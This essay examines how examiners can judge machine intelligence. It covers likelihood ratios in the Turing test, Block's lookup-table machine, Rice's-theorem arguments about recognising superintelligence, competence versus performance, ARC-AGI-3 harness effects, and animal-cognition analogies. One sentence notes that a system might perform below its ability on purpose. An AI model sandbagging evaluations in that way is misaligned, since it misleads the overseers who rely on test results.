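The 90% pass rate depends on general systems resembling us closely enough to do well on a test designed for us. If the only general systems are unlike us and pass just 30% of the time, the same rate as systems without general intelligence, then 70 of every hundred in each group fail. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a failure leaves the examiner's odds unchanged.

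In practice, a tester will not know whether a general system would be humanlike or unhuman. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, then out of 100 general systems she should expect 5 humanlike ones and 35 unhuman ones to fail, along with 70 of the systems that are not general. A system that fails then has a 40 in 110 chance of being general, or about 36%. If it is general, there is a 35 in 40 chance that it is unhuman.

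Repeating the test hardly helps in the mixed case. If the system fails a second time, and the two results are independent for each kind of system, the probability of general intelligence falls only from 36% to 34%. It would fall from 12.5% to 2% if every general system were humanlike. The drop is smaller in the mixed case because the first failure removed most of the humanlike candidates, and a second cannot separate unhuman general systems from the rest. The examiner would need a test on which unhuman general systems do better than systems without general intelligence.

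These percentages are invented, but Jones and Bergen's results include a similar real case. With minimal instructions, GPT-4o lost 79% of its games and ELIZA lost 77%. A single loss would therefore barely help us tell which of the two was playing, since the likelihood ratio is only about 1.03. Yet GPT-4o can write working programs and translate between languages, while ELIZA mostly rearranges what people type to it.

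An examiner can estimate how often people pass a test by giving it to a sample of people. To estimate how often nonhuman general systems pass, she would need systems she already knew to be nonhuman and general, but identifying those is the problem she started with.

### A machine with every answer written down

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent. He imagined programmers writing down, in advance, a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could say at every point in a conversation of limited length. When a message arrives, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply, without working anything out. Block thought that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the people who had written them.

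A table that stores a reply for every possible conversation has to be enormous. Suppose the interrogator can choose among 10,000 sentences at each turn. The table needs 10,000 replies for the first turn and 100 million for the second, because any of 10,000 sentences can follow each of the 10,000 possible openings. Every further turn multiplies the number by 10,000, so a conversation of ten turns needs about 10^40 entries. The machine's own sentences don't add to the count because the table determines them.

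Block argued against the view that being intelligent just means being able to give sensible replies. The machine only has to be logically possible to count against that view, and he did not claim that anyone could build it. His example shows that no test of limited length can prove, from the answers alone, how a machine produces them. For any such test that a thinking machine would pass, a table could in principle give identical answers.

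Block's machine, which takes its replies from a table, really can hold a conversation for ten turns, but it cannot continue to an eleventh. For an examiner who cares about what a machine can do, the practical danger of a finite test is that she will take success on the questions she asked as a sign of success on questions she did not ask, which does not follow when the answers come from a table.

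The table's physical size gives her good reason to dismiss it in practice. Picking out one of 10,000 replies takes about 14 bits of storage. Even if each bit needed only one carbon atom, a table with 10^40 entries would weigh nearly three trillion tonnes. Twenty turns would need 10^80 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine that fits inside a building and copes with any conversation of that length must use less storage by exploiting regularities in the questions, for example by adding numbers instead of storing every possible sum.

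That argument works only if the examiner asks questions that the machine's builders could not have prepared for. A smaller table could cover the most likely conversations, since many people will ask about the same things, such as the weather, the weekend or the capital of France. Suppose a machine had room for 10^25 replies, far fewer than it needs for ten turns. If the examiner picked her sentences at random, the table could cover six turns completely, but the chance that it had a reply ready on the seventh would be less than one in a thousand.

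Turing had something similar in mind when he compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the interrogator asks a machine that has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. He then points out that Christmas is a winter's day. Each question depends on the last answer, so someone who had only memorised a lecture on the sonnet would soon be unable to answer.

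In some subjects an examiner can easily set new questions. There are about 8 × 10^19 ways to choose two ten-digit numbers in order, and no existing computer could store all their products. A machine that reliably multiplies pairs picked at random by the examiner must therefore be calculating, and she can check its answers with a pocket calculator. Computer scientists have taken random challenges much further in interactive proofs. In most subjects, though, the examiner must be able to invent a new question and recognise a good answer to it. Few people could do either in research-level mathematics, and nobody can yet do either in subjects that humans have not discovered.

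### The argument from Rice's theorem

Block's machine shows that a passed test is not a proof. A more ambitious argument concludes that we "may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". The words are from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They rely on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about what one computer program can determine about others. Set out in full, the argument runs:

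1. Everything a machine does is the behaviour of some computer program.
2. Some programs are superintelligent and some are not.
3. Whether a program is superintelligent depends only on which outputs it gives for which inputs.
4. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, then no procedure can say correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. This is Rice's theorem.
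5. So no procedure can say correctly, for every program, whether it is superintelligent.
6. So we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

Today's AI systems run on ordinary computers, so there is little reason to dispute the claim that machines run programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) extends this claim to any physical device, based on the widely held view that no physical process can compute anything that an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory could not. It is also plausible that some programs are superintelligent and others are not. A pocket calculator's program is not superintelligent, and Fox sees no good reason to think that only living tissue could be.

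The theorem itself is beyond dispute, and its proof rests on the *halting problem*. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Turing showed that no procedure can correctly predict which will happen in every case. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applied it to the program's own text, then stopped if it was predicted to run for ever and ran for ever if it was predicted to stop. The procedure would therefore be wrong about this program.

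The step from there to superintelligence slightly adapts a construction that Alfonseca and colleagues use for a different property. Suppose there were a perfect recogniser, a procedure that correctly determines whether any given program is superintelligent. Let T be a program that may or may not finish, and let S be a program known to be superintelligent. A third program, W, responds to any question by first running T and discarding the result. If T finishes, W then runs S on the question and gives S's answer.

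If T finishes, W answers every question exactly as S does, so W is superintelligent. If T never finishes, W never answers anything, so it is not. The recogniser's verdict on W would therefore show whether T finishes. Since this works for any T, a perfect recogniser would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no perfect recogniser exists.

### Fox's objection

Under the construction, W counts as superintelligent however long it takes to reply. If T takes a billion years to finish, W is silent for a billion years. Fox doubts that anyone would call such a program intelligent. He imagines that OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each query. He thinks the delay would affect our view of its intelligence, however good the answers were. The objection is stronger for superintelligence, which is usually defined as beating people at every intellectual activity,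 because some of those activities, such as very fast chess, depend on speed.

Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend only on a program's inputs and outputs, which Fox calls *semantic*. He calls a property *syntactic* if two programs can give the same outputs for the same inputs and yet only one of them has it. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, as if it covered every property that some programs have and others lack. In the standard mathematical model, for instance, some programs have exactly twelve internal states and others do not, yet anyone can check this by counting them.

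Fox then proves that a property with a time limit cannot be semantic. A programmer can add pointless loops to any program that meets the limit until it runs too slowly. The slowed program still gives the same output for every input, but it no longer has the property. So if intelligence requires a certain speed, the third premise is false and Rice's theorem does not apply.

Suppose that a superintelligent program must answer within an hour. Then W qualifies only if T finishes in well under an hour, which anyone can check by timing T. We no longer learn anything from the recogniser's verdict on W that we could not have learned without it, so the contradiction in the construction disappears.

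Fox conjectures that intelligence involves a time limit, but he does not claim that a perfect recogniser exists. He proves that some syntactic properties are undecidable too, meaning no procedure gives the right answer for every program. He thinks the question about intelligence will stay open until someone defines the word precisely enough.

His caution is justified, because a time limit alone does not always remove the difficulty. A definition might require good answers to questions of every length, with more time allowed for longer ones. We could then build a program that runs T for only as many steps as the question has letters. If T has not finished by then, the program answers as S would. If it has, the program prints nonsense. The program always replies promptly, but it gives good answers to questions of every length only if T never finishes. A perfect recogniser for this definition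 would therefore again solve the halting problem.

The impossibility that follows from Rice's theorem disappears if the definition limits both the length of the test and the time for each reply. Block's machine needed 10^40 entries to cover ten-turn conversations. An examiner who could restart a machine as often as she liked, and could tell good replies from bad ones, could in principle try all of those conversations and reach a verdict on any machine. In practice she could never get through that many, and her ability to judge the replies would also be an obstacle.

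### From every program to one machine

Even if Fox were wrong about speed, the last step of the argument would not follow. As Fox himself points out when he introduces the theorem, it rules out a method that decides the matter for every program but leaves open what we can find out about any one of them. We may therefore still be able to gather good evidence about a particular machine.

Whether a program correctly adds any two whole numbers depends only on its inputs and outputs, and some programs do it while others do not. By Rice's theorem, then, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it adds correctly. People can still recognise a working adding machine. Engineers can prove that a particular program adds correctly if they wrote it in a way that makes the proof possible. A shopkeeper who knows nothing about its design can try a few hundred sums and be confident enough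 to use it.

The programs on which every general procedure fails include ones like W, built so that their behaviour depends on an unsolved question about another program. People do not need to recognise superintelligence in all of these. Fox, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, notes that people do not have to judge an arbitrary machine from outer space, because they decide what goes into the machines they build. He adds that this advantage is smaller than it sounds, since developers understand very little of how their most advanced systems work.

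A developer can nevertheless restart a system, vary its instructions, ask it thousands of new questions and compare it with earlier versions. Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. With the earlier figures of 90% and 30%, five passes in a row would raise even odds to 243 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. This assumes the results are independent. Five conversations about everyday life would not be independent, because a system that had learned to imitate small talk would probably pass them all.

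## When test scores and real abilities come apart

A test can fail to reveal an ability that a system has, or let a system pass without the ability, and repeating the test will not correct either error. Psychologists had this problem with infants, chimpanzees and a horse long before anyone tested a language model.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, what she knows about her language, from her *performance*, what she does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who has never learned Mandarin and cannot follow a conversation in it lacks the knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines.

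The word "knowledge" fits people better than machines, so *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This is close to the ordinary idea of ability. *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises a definition by Harding and Sharadin that also requires the system to succeed reliably when it "tries", and not by coincidence.

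Firestone's examples show how researchers can separate performance from ability. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists showed babies a puppet show in which an object floated without support, the babies stared at it for longer than at an object resting on a surface. They apparently expected it to fall, and had been dropping toys because they could not control their hands well. The puppet show revealed this because the babies only had to watch. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks we can now be more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, because the most obvious alternative explanation, their vocal tract, cannot account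 for Nim's failure to learn the grammar.

### How examiners underrate language models

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf think AI researchers readily suspect that a good score overstates a model's ability, but seldom suspect that a bad score understates it. They call this an *anthropocentric bias* because it means holding models to human standards without a good reason. They describe three kinds of obstacle that examiners overlook, and one prejudice.

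A test may require something besides the ability in question. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether small language models follow English grammar. They asked the models which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and had them reply with a number. They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The models often did better on the second measure. Answering the question required them to judge grammar, which is a different skill from following it.

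Comparisons with people are especially easy to distort in this way. One team found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but it had given only the people instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' instructions, the models did as well as the people or better.

A model may also need more computation than the examiner allows. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can repeat its internal processing many times before it answers, without producing any text. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and had to get larger jars "because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" for the blank, but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". An examiner who allowed only a few repetitions would have recorded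 a failure of common sense.

Interference between two processes inside a model is harder to see from outside. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The network memorised its training examples and later developed a general method, but the memorised answers interfered with its answers to new sums until further training removed them. For part of its training, the network got sums wrong even though it contained a working method for them.

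Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the prejudice of dismissing a successful method because people do not use it. Nanda's network added numbers by turning them into rotations around a circle and combining them with trigonometry. Hardly anyone adds like that, but the method works for sums that were not in the network's training data. Millière and Rathkopf think this kind of generality makes a system competent. By that standard, a table of memorised sums would not be competent, even if people had worked out every sum in it in the ordinary way.

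Someone determined to defend a model could blame any failure on these obstacles. The way to test such an explanation is to remove the obstacle. If it caused the failure, the model should then succeed. A long dispute about scrambled alphabets shows how this kind of test can work, and how messy it can be.

### The scrambled alphabet

If *abcd* becomes *abce*, what should *ijkl* become? Most people say *ijkm*. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most puzzles of this sort, and concluded that it could reason by analogy. But the ordinary alphabet appears all over the internet, so the model might have relied on familiar sequences. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), found that GPT-3 did much worse when the puzzles used an invented alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t n j*. In that alphabet, if *xylk* becomes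 *xylw*, then *fztn* should become *fztj*.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) compared three GPT models with 263 people on analogy puzzles that used the alphabet. They altered the alphabet by moving between two and twenty letters or by replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply when the alphabet was altered. On the most complex puzzles, both did badly even with the normal alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' reasoning was less robust than human reasoning.

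Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that difficulty with counting explained the poor results. To use an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position in the list, and language models were known to count badly. They gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. It often wrote code to find the letters' positions without being told to, and it then did about as well as people. Without code, it did significantly worse.

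This is good evidence that an obstacle had hidden some ability, but not that the obstacle was counting. Lewis and Mitchell's models could mostly name the next or previous letter in a scrambled alphabet when asked. Webb and colleagues also told GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, whereas with code it usually wrote out its reasoning first. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from writing out the reasoning.

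Later models have made the dispute largely outdated. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 99% of scrambled-alphabet puzzles with one-letter steps and 97% of those with two-letter steps. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, people solved 51.5% of puzzles with two-letter steps. Results for other models varied widely, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, solved only 29.5% of the puzzles with two-letter steps. GPT-5.4's success does not show that GPT-4 had the same ability in 2024. All of the new puzzles also used one scrambled alphabet from an existing benchmark, which might have been in the models' training data. An examiner could easily rule that out by shuffling the letters again.

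### The ARC-AGI-3 games

The largest known gap between a model's test score and its real ability comes from ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize designed to measure the learning that Chollet's definition emphasises. Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player gets no explanation of what her actions do or which object she controls. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles, so she has to use what she has learned. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the 135 games are public and 110 are held back for testing and competitions.

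The scoring rewards learning from few moves. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the examiner divides the human baseline for a level by the number of actions the model used, then squares the result. If the baseline is 40 actions, a model that takes 50 scores 64% for the level and one that takes 80 scores 25%. A model scores zero on any level it doesn't finish. Most people would also fall well short of 100% by this measure, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

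In spring 2026 the best models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models. The models often noticed that an action rotated an object without working out why that would be useful. They also mistook new games for Tetris or Frogger. In one game Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions, but this was a false positive, since it wrongly believed that a click teleported its character. The second level depended on the real rule, and Opus never recovered.

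ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled the company's researchers because it had finished a Pokémon game and solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

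OpenAI's researchers turned on two settings used in the company's own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. This casts some doubt on ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis. Its staff had noticed that GPT-5.5 would suggest the right idea about a game and then start again with other theories. The model might have done so because the original setup discarded its reasoning after every move. This explanation fits Opus less well, since Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and stick to it.

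OpenAI had an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra show the same effect.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning and history preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Held back | 0.43% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Held back | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Held back | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW did so too, and that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in two months.

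With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% on the second. There should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the way the second harness handled the history probably mattered too.

Where its memory was intact, Astra also learned quickly. On average it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. It now thinks leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules.

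Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand. For example, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" lists, in order, the changes to make to two mechanisms that Astra had labelled by colour. ARC Prize's staff could decode such notes because they knew the game. Someone who didn't know it might mistake this correct plan for gibberish.

By November 2026 the strongest models scored close to 100%, so the games could no longer distinguish between them, although ARC Prize's *Results* still lists some smaller models below 6%. The scores on that list are not all comparable. The 7.78% for GPT-5.6 matches the result on the standard harness, while the 99.95% for GPT-6 is close to Astra's best score on the more generous harness.

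### Two readings of the gap

ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a fair test of the model alone. Every company's model gets the same simple interface, which supplies all the information needed to solve the games, and each model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage under these conditions. This argument has some merit, because choosing what to record is a useful skill, and a scientist who keeps poor notes will repeat old mistakes. Also, the more the surrounding software does, the harder it is to tell what the model contributed. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

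On the other reading, the standard harness hid an ability that Astra already had. The human testers remembered their own thoughts between moves. If ARC Prize had wiped their memories after every move and left them only brief notes, many would have played badly, and nobody would have concluded that people cannot learn simple games. Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, which either give both sides the same constraints or allow for any differences. By that standard, comparing people who have memories with a model that doesn't is weak evidence of which learns better.

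The second reading is more convincing if the question is what Astra can do. The more generous harness preserved what Astra itself had produced and added no information about the games, so Astra did the learning, under conditions close to ordinary use. The 62.7% is also a real result, but it measures only how well Astra plays when it has to rely on its own notes.

Other additions are harder to classify. In a third harness, Astra could run code, and it wrote maze solvers and programs that predicted how guards would move. The human testers couldn't run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A harness that contained hints about particular games would be worse still, because part of the success would be due to whoever wrote the hints. An examiner would need to know which kind of help Nvidia's harness gave in order to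 interpret the result.

ARC Prize can check every move Astra makes, but it cannot see the reasoning that the generous harness preserves, so it has to guess at some of the thinking behind those moves.

All of these are accidental ways for a score to fall short, but a system might also perform below its ability on purpose.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 1904 a German commission concluded that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic. Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof, even when his trainer was absent, which seemed to rule out a trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions and what the horse could see. Hans failed if he could not see the questioner's face or if the questioner did not know the answer. By 1907 Pfungst had worked out that people's expressions changed slightly when the tapping reached the right number, and that Hans stopped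 in response. Pfungst could not suppress this cue even when he tried.

The commission that examined the horse Clever Hans made a false positive error by crediting him with arithmetic. It also made a false negative error by missing that he was extremely good at reading human faces, which nobody had thought to test. Pfungst's control was to have the questioner not know the answer. This is simple to copy as long as a colleague knows the answer and can grade the reply afterwards.

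The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who worked with Lewis on the scrambled alphabets, retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She describes several ways for a language model to get undeserved credit. One is *contamination*, where the test questions were in the model's training data. A model may also piece together an answer from similar questions it has seen, or exploit an accidental pattern in the test. Keeping the questions secret, as ARC Prize does with most of its games, prevents contamination but not necessarily the other problems.

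Small changes to a question can reveal that a model's test score overstates its ability. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this.

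Mitchell's own group looked for cases where solvers gave the right answer for the wrong reason. The group gave people and several models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which the solver sees how some coloured grids change and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. It also asked them to state the rule in words. When they produced the correct grid, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In one case, o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid.

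Some of the models' other rules fitted the examples without using the intended idea. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, and sometimes reasoned about the numbers. Millière and Rathkopf would warn against dismissing such a rule just because a person looking at colours would never think of it. But the rule would be poor if it depended on the arbitrary choice of number for each colour. An examiner could test this by assigning the colours different numbers and checking whether the model still succeeded.

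When the same models received the puzzles as pictures, they solved few of them. But they sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because they had got something like the size of the grid wrong. An examiner who looked only at the final grids would have made the opposite error and underestimated their reasoning.

Mitchell published an article on six principles for testing AI models in *AI Magazine* in 2026. Her advice to examiners is:

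1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design controls that could prove it wrong.
3. Vary the questions to see whether the ability is robust.
4. Ask how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the failures, and publish results that disappoint you.

She considers the second perhaps the most important, and illustrates it with a dispute about infants. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third puppet push it down, and nearly all reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helpful scenes. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, the babies showed no preference. In 2024 a replication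 across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

Mitchell regrets that such exchanges are rare in AI, and they are also slow. The dispute about the puppets took 17 years, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 100% within 2026. Examiners who follow her advice will often be studying a model that its developer has already replaced. They also need to understand a task well enough to know which changes to a question should make no difference, which becomes harder as the task approaches the limits of their own skill.

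### Easy questions that models get wrong

Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* avoids that difficulty because its examiners understand every question. The five best models' scores fell from 96–98% on a single try to an average of 86% when they had to be right every time. The human results make it doubtful that this drop proves the models lack some basic human ability. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the main version of each question, which is below the single-try accuracy of all five models.

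Kelly and colleagues did not test people for consistency. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each of four similar questions correctly, and her mistakes were independent, she would get all four right only about 68% of the time. The models had to answer each of the four correctly four times. The comparison is rough because the examiners kept questions that most people got right and that some model had got wrong. Even so, occasional mistakes on easy questions do not by themselves distinguish machines from people.

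The pattern of mistakes is more informative. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, mostly misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. *HumanSightBench*, another benchmark from November 2026, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. In 40% of the mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

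They also varied how much the models could reason before answering, which directly tests one of Millière and Rathkopf's obstacles. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from high to low effort, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions. More computation removed many of the mathematical failures seen at low effort, so those were failures of performance. The visual failures mostly remained, which makes them better evidence of a real weakness, much as Nim's failure became better evidence once he no longer had to speak.

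For nearly every group of four similar questions, the leading models answered at least one correctly at least once, so their weakness is not a general inability to see. But in one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of the question, while the other three versions caused very little trouble. An examiner who chose that version would have rated the models much lower than one who chose any of the others.

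People and models also found different types of question hard. Among all the candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on vision. Models scored highest on mathematics, at 98%, and lowest on vision, at 83%. Across 19 narrower types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the types that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. A person who tests a model with the questions she finds easiest will therefore tend to choose those it answers least accurately.

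## Minds that perceive a different world

When a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, the examiner can look at the same picture and find the mistake. She loses that advantage if the model is responding to something she cannot perceive. Biologists have dealt with this problem for about a century, because many of the animals they study sense things that people do not.

### The tick's three signals

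The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt*, "environment", as a technical term for the part of the world that a particular animal can sense and act on. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, Uexküll (1934) described an animal's umwelt as made up of its perception world, which is everything it perceives, and its effect world, which is everything it brings about.

Uexküll's best-known example is a tick on a branch, waiting for a mammal to pass underneath. Only three of the hundreds of signals the mammal gives off affect the tick, and they do so in a fixed order. Butyric acid from the mammal's skin glands makes the tick let go and fall. Landing on hair makes it stop responding to the smell and run about. When it reaches a patch of bare skin, the warmth makes it bore into the skin. Uexküll thought such a poor umwelt was an advantage, because it makes the tick's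 behaviour reliable.

An examiner who spoke to a waiting tick and showed it coloured shapes would conclude that it could do nothing, but she would see it respond if she exposed it to a little butyric acid.

Uexküll also described an experiment in which the animal does respond, but in a way that looks stupid. Researchers moved a beehive two metres while most of the bees were out. The returning bees gathered in the air where the entrance had been, and took about five minutes to fly to the hive. Bees whose feelers the researchers had cut off flew straight to it. Uexküll inferred that bees normally use their feelers to help track their own movements and find their way home, and rely on sight only when they have lost their feelers. Someone who knew only about sight would have thought the injured bees were more intelligent.

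He treated an animal's umwelt as a piece cut out of its surroundings, and by "surroundings" he meant the world as humans know it. This fits the tick, since people can smell butyric acid and chemists can measure it. It fits less well for animals whose umwelten include things that ours lacks. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) mentions bees, which see ultraviolet markings on flowers, and migratory birds, which detect the Earth's magnetic field.

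Uexküll would not have said that a machine has an umwelt. He wrote that anyone who believes living things are only machines should give up hope of glimpsing their worlds. But Bosch and colleagues extend the term to artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models. In their view, a network's umwelt depends on its design, training data and training goal. The broader use is acceptable here because this section considers only what a system responds to and what it can do in response.

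Even a very simple machine can puzzle observers in this way. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, called "tortoises", that steered by light. Murdeshwar repeats a report that they seemed fascinated by women's legs, possibly because nylon stockings reflected light. The behaviour looked like a human interest in legs, but it made sense once somebody considered what the robots' sensors detected.

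### What a bat can do and what it is like to be one

In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we cannot conceive of a bat's experience. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, which doesn't work like any of our senses. Someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth learns only what it would be like for her to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Her imagination can draw only on her own experience.

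Nagel's argument starts from a good deal of knowledge about what bats can do, although readers sometimes take it to mean that bats' minds are closed to us. He treats it as established that echoes let bats judge distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as well as we do by sight, then asks a further question about experience. In *Objective bat phenomenology*, Nagel also later denied that he thought we can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat.

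People recognised that bats could avoid obstacles in the dark more than 140 years before they could detect the signal behind this ability. In the 1790s Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats still flew around obstacles, and Louis Jurine found that bats with plugged ears collided with them. This was good evidence that bats needed their ears to avoid obstacles, but nobody knew what they were listening to until 1938, when Donald Griffin and the physicist George Pierce pointed an ultrasonic detector at some and picked up calls too high-pitched for humans to hear.

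Nagel makes the same point in reverse by imagining a Martian scientist who has no vision and studies lightning. The Martian could never grasp how lightning looks to us, but could understand it as a physical event because other senses and instruments can detect its effects. An ability also affects what happens, such as whether the bat catches the moth, and an examiner can often observe that effect from outside.

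Claus Emmeche asked in 2001 whether a robot could have an umwelt. According to Murdeshwar, he thought it would be hard for outsiders to tell, because an umwelt is subjective and nobody can see all of it from outside. With animals we can at least reason from shared ancestry or similar organs, but with robots we have neither. This makes it very hard to know what a machine experiences, if it experiences anything. The difficulty is smaller when testing abilities, because an examiner can change the light in the room and watch where the robot goes, provided she thinks to try it.

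### Animals that failed because of the test

Gibbons once had a reputation for being less intelligent than other apes. The evidence came from a test in which the experimenter lays out several strings, one attached to food, and the animal has to pick up the right one. The primatologist Frans de Waal told Mirsky (2016), in *Different Minds*, that the gibbons did nothing. They have hooklike hands, which Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* describes as excellent for swinging through trees but miserable for this kind of handling. In 1967 Benjamin Beck reported that when he raised the strings off the surface so that the gibbons could grasp them, they did as well as other primates.

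Later work supports his diagnosis. In *Object manipulation to obtain a food reward in hoolock gibbons, Bunopithecus hoolock*, Cunningham, Anderson and Mootnick gave gibbons a rake-like tool that could bring food within reach. The gibbons used it successfully in under 90 seconds the first time they saw it, with no training. Bird researchers have had a similar worry. *Patterned-String Tasks*, a study of parrots, notes several suggestions that fine motor skill affects which species can solve string problems.

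An animal that succeeds at a string-pulling task may understand that pulling the string brings the food, or it may keep pulling because it sees the food coming closer. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* (2024) describes research that favours the second explanation for New Caledonian crows. Inexperienced crows could not solve a task with a broken string when they could not watch the reward approach. Beck's work showed that gibbons had been underrated compared with other primates, but not that any of these primates understood strings.

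Elephants did badly on tests that required them to reach food with a stick. De Waal argues that picking up the stick interferes with finding the food, because an elephant smells with the same trunk it would use to hold the stick. In 2011 Preston Foerder and colleagues offered three Asian elephants at the National Zoo in Washington a choice of objects, with food hanging out of reach. None used a stick to get the food, but a seven-year-old male called Kandula eventually pushed a large plastic cube under it and stood on the cube. He later fetched the cube from other places, used different objects when it was missing, and stacked smaller ones to try to get higher.

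Kandula was one of three elephants tested, and the two adult females never solved the problem. His success refutes the claim that no elephant can solve it, but a single success is weak evidence of how many can.

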